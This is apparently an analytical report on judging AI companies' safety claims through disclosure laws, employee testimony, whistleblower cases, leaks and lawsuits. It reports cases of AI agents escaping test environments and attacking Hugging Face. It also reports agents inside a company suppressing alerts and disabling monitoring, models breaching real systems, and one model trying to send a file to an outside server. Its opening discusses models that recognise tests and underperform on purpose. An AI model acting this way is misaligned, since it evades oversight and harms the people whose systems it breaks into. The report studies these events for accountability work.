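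Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, considers alignment assessments, the tests that look for misalignment, less reliable than companies suggest in system cards and risk reports. Models can probably tell when they are being tested, and they could plausibly underperform on purpose. If a badly behaved model would behave well whenever it recognised a test, then good behaviour in the test is little evidence of safety, because a dangerous model is almost as likely to show it as a safe one. The problem also affects outside evaluators. Redwood observes that METR relies on similar claims of reliability in its first Frontier Risk Report, although METR is more open about its uncertainty.

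The Future of Life Institute gave a more favorable assessment in July 2026. It credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and misalignment that used strong elicitation, and OpenAI with strong external testing. Companies may have improved since the 2025 criticisms. But the Institute also compares companies with one another, while AI Lab Watch and Redwood ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the best evidence in the industry could still fall short of that standard.

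Companies can reply that they leave out some details for good reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what this industry body considers safe to publish. The public tier includes high-level findings, results on public benchmarks, and the study's limitations. Fully specified threat models, in-depth methods and detailed interpretation go only to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities stay private. This is a sensible precaution for biology, where an exact description of what a model can do might help an attacker. But it also withholds from the public much of what a reader would need to check the company's conclusion.

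STREAM partly addresses the problem of companies withholding sensitive details. A company can withhold such a detail and still get credit if an outside party attests that the company did what the criterion requires. Secrecy also does not justify every omission. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish one redacted question from a private test without giving away the rest.

### Reasoning from silence

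Readers often have to interpret a report that doesn't mention a subject. Economists have a well-known argument that readers should then assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not.

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score and can prove it for free. A company may stay silent but cannot lie. If nobody discloses, customers assume every company is average, at 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing its score. Customers realise that the companies still silent score between 0 and 50, so they lower their estimate for those companies to 25. Now those above 25 gain by publishing, and the process continues until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent. Economists call this "unravelling", and if it worked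 perfectly, no disclosure law would be necessary.

It stops early if disclosure hurts the company. Suppose publishing does as much harm as losing 10 points, because it takes staff time, creates legal risk or helps competitors. A company at 20 then gains nothing by publishing, because customers already assume the silent companies average 10, and the harm cancels the 10-point gain. Every company below 20 stays silent. The silent companies are still worse than the rest, but customers can't tell one at 19 from one at 0.

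Security concerns strongly discourage companies from disclosing information on particular subjects, such as how they protect model weights. The Frontier Model Forum adds that how widely some information should be shared may depend on the test results. A company that finds a dangerous capability might therefore publish less than one that finds nothing. Its silence would be a bad sign about the model, but it would not show that the company had been careless, since it had run the test.

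The argument also holds only if the audience reacts to what companies publish or withhold. If customers keep assuming that silent companies are average, only companies above 50 have a reason to publish. If customers choose models by price and performance alone, no company has a reason to publish. Regulators or journalists may react when customers don't, but a company may care less about them.

The argument makes two further assumptions that fit AI companies badly. The first is that a developer knows what a safety test would show. Some developers never run the test and so have nothing to disclose, which means a developer with alarming results can stay silent and look like one of them. The second is that companies do not lie. Outsiders usually cannot verify a published safety claim, so the argument depends on a law or a fear of exposure to keep companies honest.

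### DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3.2 in December 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the model was competitive with those of the leading American companies, though slightly behind, and that its system card mentioned no safety evaluations. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results.

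DeepSeek's silence about whether it tested V3.2 for dangerous capabilities lowers the probability that it did, by an amount that depends on how often developers that test publish their results. A developer that ran no tests is certain to report none. If developers that do test publish 80% of the time, they stay silent 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.2, and an initial 50% probability that DeepSeek tested falls to 17%. If they publish only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls to 41%.

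These rates are illustrative, and so is the starting point. The table shows how the answer changes with both.

| Probability of tests before reading the card | After silence, if testers publish 80% of the time | After silence, if testers publish 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 17% | 41% |
| 80% | 44% | 74% |

Silence lowers the probability in every case, but the result ranges from 5% to 74%. Two assessors would disagree mostly because they started with different beliefs about DeepSeek and different estimates of how often companies keep test results private.

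The publishing rate is hard to estimate because unpublished tests are hard to count. An estimate based on companies known for transparency would be high, but Reed and colleagues mention that some other developers had released no report for their flagship models, or reports with too little on chemical and biological tests to compare. An assessor could look at DeepSeek's earlier releases, and at cases where a leak or a later paper revealed tests that a company had not announced. A credible account of unpublished tests of V3.2 itself would be stronger evidence than DeepSeek's silence.

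Transformer began by saying that DeepSeek "does not appear" to have tested the model and ended by referring to its "apparent negligence". The second phrase is much stronger, and a 17% or 41% chance of being wrong is high for an accusation of negligence. It is safer to report that DeepSeek's system card contained no dangerous-capability results, which anyone can confirm, and that the company probably ran no such tests, given stated assumptions that others can reject.

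Transformer's objection to the silence doesn't depend on settling this. It thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall it. The case for publishing tests before release is therefore stronger for these models than for ones a company can withdraw.

### What the law requires companies to report

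Reporting laws can create some of the conditions the economic argument depends on, because companies can be penalized for staying silent or lying. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended text is very similar to California's law.

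The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks |
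| What it files privately | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Its framework, a full report on each model, and incident reports |
| With whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| What it may leave out in public | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | The same | Material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
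| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to the Commission's information requests |

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. If a company never committed to a particular test in its framework, it can lawfully omit that test from its report, and readers can infer little from the omission, but if it did commit to the test, the omission is strong evidence that something went wrong.

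A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore tell a declared redaction from an ordinary gap, and the full version should still exist if a court asks for it later.

Both American laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, but the public will get anonymised annual reports on incidents, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

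However, the definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody might not qualify, so an empty incident record would not show that nothing had gone wrong that year.

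New York goes further than California in a few ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, and face a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in it. The New York office can also write rules that add reporting requirements.

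California and New York both ban materially false statements about compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that misreads its own ambiguous framework may therefore have a defence, so vague drafting offers some legal protection as well as discretion. Both states also ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban also covers smaller frontier developers.

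*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. This description is fair about trust but generous about verification, because the act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports without giving it the power to inspect a company's systems or demand its test records. The report concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the matter, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

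### The first alleged breaches

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first prominent allegation that a company had violated SB 53. Nolan reports that OpenAI was "confident" of its compliance. The Attorney General, the only official who can seek the act's civil penalties for such a violation, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's policy was to give that answer whether or not it was investigating, so an assessor should not treat it as evidence for or against OpenAI.

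California's first major case against OpenAI over the safety of its frontier models arose from the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena in late September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. One possible reason is that the older laws allow broader remedies. SB 53 caps its civil penalties, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging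 Face Hack* (2026).

The suit is partly about what OpenAI said about its own safety practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

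One fact in the complaint comes from OpenAI, which says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Admissions like this usually deserve more weight than assurances, because a company has little reason to invent a failure. But this one also partly serves OpenAI's interest, since knowing about the attack and letting it continue would have been worse.

Bonta also used OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Prosecutors can hardly ignore such an admission. But other developers will have noticed that the disclosure was used in a lawsuit, and some may decide to publish less. If they do, even careful companies will stay silent more often, and assessors will be able to infer less from a company's silence.

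## Weighing testimony from current and former employees

Employees can fill some of the gaps that companies leave in their own reports. They sit in the meetings, read the internal messages, and know whether a test finished before or after a launch. But they also misremember, guess at what they did not see, and have reasons to speak or keep quiet. Assessors can rarely interview employees themselves, so they mostly rely on resignation posts, open letters and interviews with reporters.

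### Questions to ask about a witness

An assessor should first separate what a witness saw from what the witness concluded. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, talked to Fortune (2024) about a run of departures among the company's safety staff. He could not speak to everyone's reasons but suspected that his colleagues shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. Kokotajlo can testify directly to his own reasons for leaving, but he made clear that he was guessing at his colleagues' reasons. A reader who sees only the headline may not notice the difference.

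A witness's role limits what they could have seen. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. He was well placed to know whether his team got the computing power it asked for, but less so to know how the company protected its model weights.

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo gave Fortune a count of OpenAI's remaining safety staff four months after he had left. Outsiders can check a headcount against LinkedIn profiles, which Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* used to confirm one of the departures. They can't check a company's practices that way, and a company can rewrite its framework or replace its monitoring software within months. An account of 2024 is therefore weak evidence about a model released two years later, though it remains good evidence about 2024.

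What a witness stands to gain or lose also matters. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI (Fortune, 2024), so he stood to gain if people thought less of OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, had the opposite incentive, because OpenAI offered to support his future research when he resigned in October 2024. He still wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Criticism from someone with a reason to be polite deserves extra weight. But Brundage added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute his statement, and that being ready now is a different question from being on track to be ready in time.

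An assessor looks for a document or a second witness to support an account, and checks how that witness learned of the events. Suppose one employee's account is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. A second account of the same quality, from someone who witnessed the events independently, raises the combined ratio to 16. If the second person only heard the story from the first, the ratio stays close to 4, even if many newspapers quote both people.

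### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave and criticise a company are not typical of its staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Transformer notes that Kokotajlo, Leike and two other safety-minded employees who later left, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, all appear not to have signed. They disagreed with most of their colleagues well before they left. They may have been right, and they worked closer to the risks than most signatories did, but their views are not a representative sample of staff opinion. The signatures are an imperfect sample too, since at least one signatory changed their mind after learning more, according to Obsolete.

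Other pressures keep people quiet. Employees often hold much of their wealth in company shares. They sign confidentiality agreements, and they may want another job in an industry with few large employers. These pressures are strongest for current employees, who also have the most up-to-date knowledge.

Selection makes public testimony harsher than average, while fear and money reduce how much of it there is, so the two biases do not cancel out. An assessor who reads five harsh accounts may have found the five angriest people in the company, or five of the fifty who would say the same if they could speak without risk.

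Grievance and rivalry should lower an assessor's trust in opinions more than in specific factual statements. Anger could easily influence a dismissed employee's description of the culture as "reckless". The same person's statement that a named team received a test result on a certain date deserves more trust, as specific statements do in a company's own reports.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the departures of 2024

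In May 2024 outsiders learned that OpenAI had been restricting what former employees could say. Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost* describes exit agreements that banned them for life from criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars for many of them. Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity, about 85% of his family's net worth, to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

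Altman confirmed the central point, acknowledging that OpenAI's exit documents contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and saying the company was changing it. Later that month OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the terms.

Because of these agreements, a former employee's silence does not necessarily mean that they have no complaint. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and replied "no comment" when someone asked him why. In June he publicly signed a letter criticising the company.

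In May, before most of his former colleagues spoke out, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team the same week, saying it would integrate the group's work across its research. The closure is consistent with Leike's account, but also with an ordinary reorganisation after both of the team's leaders resigned. The company's records could confirm or refute his specific complaint that the team was short of computing power, but no document could fully confirm his judgement about the culture.

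The "right to warn" letter followed in June. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), the group behind it included nine current and former OpenAI employees, and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed. Kokotajlo said several current OpenAI staff endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. The signatories asked AI companies for more transparency and stronger protection for whistleblowers. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their argument that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Altman had already admitted that the exit terms they complained about existed. Their broader charge, that OpenAI was racing recklessly towards AGI, remains an opinion, though one shared by several people who had worked there in different roles.

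Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, April 2024) reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He also said the company told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of a memo he had written to the board about security. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Both sides agree that he raised the concerns and that OpenAI fired him. Only the company's records, or someone else who was present, could show whether he was fired because of those concerns.

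### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that he was reacting to METR's findings on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Coxon had no inside knowledge of that attack, which involved another company's models. But he knew firsthand what his colleagues believed, and other evidence supports him on that point, since Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%.

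More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had also signed an open letter in July asking for slower development. Jasmine Wang, another OpenAI safety researcher, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If she was roughly right, worried insiders are a minority but too many to dismiss as a few malcontents. Neither the letter nor Coxon's warning helps much in judging whether a particular company kept a particular promise, because people can think the whole industry is moving too fast even if their own employer follows its safety framework exactly.

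### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak around the start of October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into it.

OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a statement of 9 October that the three safety researchers the company fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." They said the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In a separate reply, OpenAI said that each had violated policies more than once and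 that the misconduct was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them, not all of which concerned contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that he was fired over "the way I communicated with METR", although talking to METR was his job, and that he was given no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang said the only offence OpenAI named was opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, in Understanding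 AI, quotes her as saying that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

According to the Journal's investigation, OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after The Information, a technology news site, reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had worked on METR's inquiry as a contractor. METR has since hired him. He denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal,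 but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's job included talking to METR | Korbak's account; the Journal reports that OpenAI put him on the team working with METR | Well supported |
| OpenAI cited outside contacts when it fired Korbak and Balesni | Both men's accounts; OpenAI's comments about Signal fit them | Probable |
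| The three mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI's statements, without details; the researchers deny it, except that Wang admits opening the email | Not established beyond Wang's admission |
| One of them was The Information's source | Rumours inside OpenAI, which all three deny; Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and Greenblatt denies it | Not established |
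| OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns | The researchers' belief; the timing; OpenAI's denial | Not established |

The denials should carry little weight. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. Researchers who had leaked would have similar reasons to deny it. OpenAI's agreement with the safety recommendations in the researchers' open letter is also weak evidence because, as Thezvi observes, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

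The details are more useful because records could contradict them. If Wang's account is true, there should be records of requests to the IT department and a message to the executive. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which fits her account, though OpenAI could still object to how she used it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said in their letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, who could confirm or deny this. Balesni also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and there may be a record of that too. The disappearing messages, now lost, might have cleared the researchers or shown that OpenAI was right. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so their use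 is only weak evidence that someone had something to hide.

OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to say so little. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, and describing the information might reveal more of it. But until it publishes the findings of its investigation or a court obtains them, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a serious breach, overreacted to a minor one or removed its critics.

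An assessor can still judge the researchers' safety warnings. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Researchers currently monitor this by reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's own system card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model this way, so Korbak's warning was well founded whatever the reason for his dismissal.

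### What whistleblower law protects

The best-known cases involved public statements or conversations with outside researchers, but whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to governments and managers. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against them for reporting a problem and from using contracts to stop them. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.

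A dismissed employee must first show that the act protected their report and that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired the person anyway.

The three OpenAI researchers could have difficulty qualifying for protection under SB 53. They worked on safety and raised concerns internally, so some of those conversations might qualify. But a general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor may not count as reporting a specific danger. The act also does not list METR, Redwood Research or any other outside evaluator among the people an employee can safely tell. If OpenAI fired Korbak purely for how he talked to METR, the act may not protect him, even though OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR.

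SB 53 does not cover disclosures to journalists or posts on social media. It also does not cover reports from an engineer who notices a problem but has no formal responsibility for risk. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role, but it requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law or regulation. Many worrying practices, such as rushing a test that no law requires, are legal.

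European Union law protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. The Whistleblower Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act on an earlier report in time or if the public is in imminent danger. The EU AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. However, most staff at the leading developers work in the United States or Britain, so many potential witnesses would have trouble relying on the directive.

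American federal law only partly protects employees who disclose safety concerns. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to a newspaper or a nonprofit. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect current and former workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers to public safety, even where no law has been broken. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025, though its status may have changed since.

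### Companies' internal channels

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered staff a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An outsider can ask a company whether it has such a channel, but cannot easily find out whether staff trust it.

In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign asking developers to publish their whistleblowing policies and evidence of how well their reporting systems work, such as the number of reports and complaints of retaliation. At the time, OpenAI was the only major developer that had published its full policy. The Initiative also runs a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This helps people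 who have noticed something but cannot tell whether it is serious.

A company can have a good written policy but also practices that discourage people from using it, as the Future of Life Institute found at Meta. OpenAI staff also have reasons to be cautious. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry into Altman's 2023 dismissal gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators. Aschenbrenner took his security concerns to the board and believes he lost his job for it. In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help assessors tell whether a dismissed employee had broken a known rule or an unwritten one.

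### What silence from staff shows

Because employees take risks by speaking out, an assessor should be cautious about inferring from a lack of public complaints that a company has no problems. How much caution is warranted depends on how many people would know about a problem and how likely each of them is to speak.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is skipping an important safety test. If the company is running the test, there is still a 5% chance that someone complains publicly by mistake or out of spite. The table shows the assessor's estimate after hearing no complaints, assuming that each employee decides independently whether to complain.

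| Employees who would know | Chance that each speaks publicly | Probability of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1% | 30% |

If 50 people would know about a problem and are fairly willing to talk, their silence almost rules it out, but silence from five frightened people doesn't change how likely the problem is. These numbers are all invented. Secretive projects tend to be more like the second case, because few people know about them and those people have the most to lose by talking.

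Silence is even weaker evidence because employees do not really decide independently whether to speak. One dismissal can frighten everyone who hears about it. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in it, but current staff who felt that way would be unlikely to say so publicly. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Employees who do talk may have limited influence on what the public learns. Under terms agreed in November, thezvi reports, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators cannot publish what staff say without the company's attestation or independent proof.

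From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, without identifying anyone. A low total could mean companies are behaving well or their staff are afraid to report. The total would be easier to interpret if companies also published how many employees know about their internal reporting channel, how many have used it, and how many of those still work there a year later.

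## Using leaks, journalism, incident disclosures and court records

Employees who will not criticise their company in public may still talk to a reporter or pass on a document. Other facts come out because the victim of an attack notices it or a prosecutor demands records. The company does not choose what appears in these accounts, so an assessor can use them to check its self-reports. But a fact can pass through many people before it reaches an assessor, and the incidents that become public may be very different from those that don't.

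### Tracing a report to its origin

Several articles supporting the same claim are much stronger evidence if they draw on independent sources. Suppose an assessor gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and then reads three articles that support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three reporters got their information separately, the ratios multiply to 27, and the odds rise to 27 to 4, or 87%. If all three relied on the same source, the second and third articles add almost nothing, and the odds rise only to about 3 to 4, or 43%. An assessor who treated those articles as independent would be fairly confident of a claim that is more likely false than true.

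Reuters, CBS News, TheWrap and The Vanguard USA all published a figure from California's lawsuit against OpenAI of about 80 incidents involving the company's agents. All four got the figure from the office of the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, which says it came from OpenAI. The four reports therefore count as one source, an admission by the company relayed by the lawyers who are suing it.

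The wording also changed between sources. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". Bonta's press statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* referred to "at least 80 reported cyber incidents". An agent can escape its operators' control without attacking anyone, and the complaint's introduction does not define "lost control". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* was more careful, noting that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

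The number is probably sound. Bonta's lawyers would be foolish to invent an admission that OpenAI could refute from its own records, and OpenAI did not dispute it in the replies that reporters quoted. An assessor should still use the complaint's wording, since outsiders have not seen what OpenAI told the office.

To trace a report, an assessor notes whom the reporter credits for each fact and follows the credits back to someone who saw the event or holds the record. This often takes only a few minutes. For example, Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) are two editions of one news agency story. The Vanguard USA credits its account of California's lawsuit against OpenAI to Bonta's office and two other news outlets. One of them is CyberScoop, whose article *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer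 hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint directly. The complaint is public and is the best source for what California alleges.

A company's confirmation adds a source, because the company has its own records. In August 2026 The Information reported that a Meta model had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta then confirmed the breach, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, so there was little reason to doubt that it happened. Meta's explanation deserved more caution, because blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm running the test, made Meta look less responsible.

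Irregular later supported much of that explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and the public heard of the cases separately over seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports Irregular's statement that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. OpenAI said that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left test systems connected to the internet while its models believed they were in a simulation. (The attack on Hugging Face was a separate matter, in which agents got out of OpenAI's own research environment.)

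The four disclosures are good evidence that the breaches happened. They mostly show that one supplier set up its tests badly and four customers failed to notice, so they are not four independent signs that developers cannot contain their models. An assessor scoring the companies should therefore ask how each supervised its supplier.

Leaks need the same treatment as articles. A leaked document is better than someone's description of it, because readers can compare its wording with later events, but the leaker may have released only the part that supports their case. When an article cites "people familiar with the matter" without explaining how each of them knows, it is safest to count them as one source. A later company document can serve as a second source, as OpenAI's system card for Astra did for The Information's report that the model revealed less of its thinking.

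### Which incidents get attention

Reporters tend to cover conflict more than routine good practice, and famous companies more than obscure ones. They also depend on people who are willing to talk, so they learn most about companies whose staff know journalists or have recently left.

OpenAI has had the most scrutiny. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, has searched government websites for traces of OpenAI's agents. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has asked "anyone with information relevant to this case" to get in touch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That request will probably bring in more evidence about OpenAI than about its competitors. Bonta told TheWrap in September that he was examining Anthropic too, but he has sued only OpenAI.

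OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out, and closer scrutiny does turn up more stories about a company. But part of the attention reflects a real difference. Tom's Guide notes that OpenAI's agents worked around the restrictions meant to contain them, while Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their breaches to test environments that someone had wrongly left online.

The English-language press gives Chinese developers much less of this scrutiny. The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which is a reason to want the test records before relying on its claim. The claim also suggests that Alibaba might have incidents that the press doesn't report.

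An assessor learns almost nothing from the absence of news stories about a company that reporters ignore. Suppose, using invented rates, that a serious problem would lead to a news story 60% of the time at a heavily covered company and 10% of the time at an obscure one, and that 5% of companies without a problem face a false story. An assessor who starts at even odds and finds no story should lower the probability of a problem to 30% at the first company, but only to 49% at the second.

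Counting incidents also penalises companies that look for them, since a company that reviewed and published nothing would have no incidents on its record. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. In September, OpenAI published six reports at once in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, covering behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Before comparing totals, an assessor should record how many runs each company checked and over what period.

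### The incidents of 2026

The table lists some of the best-documented incidents of 2026 in chronological order. The disclosure lag is the time from when an incident happened to when it became public, given as a range where only the month of the incident is known. Most dates come from the Associated Press, and those for the May tests come from Constantin.

| Date | Incident | Who found it | Who made it public | Disclosure lag |
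|---|---|---|---|---|
| April or May | Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic, in a review of its test runs | Anthropic, 30 July | 60 to 120 days |
| May | A Meta model breached another company during a test | Irregular, which says it told developers in late July | The Information, then Meta on 5 August | 66 to 96 days |
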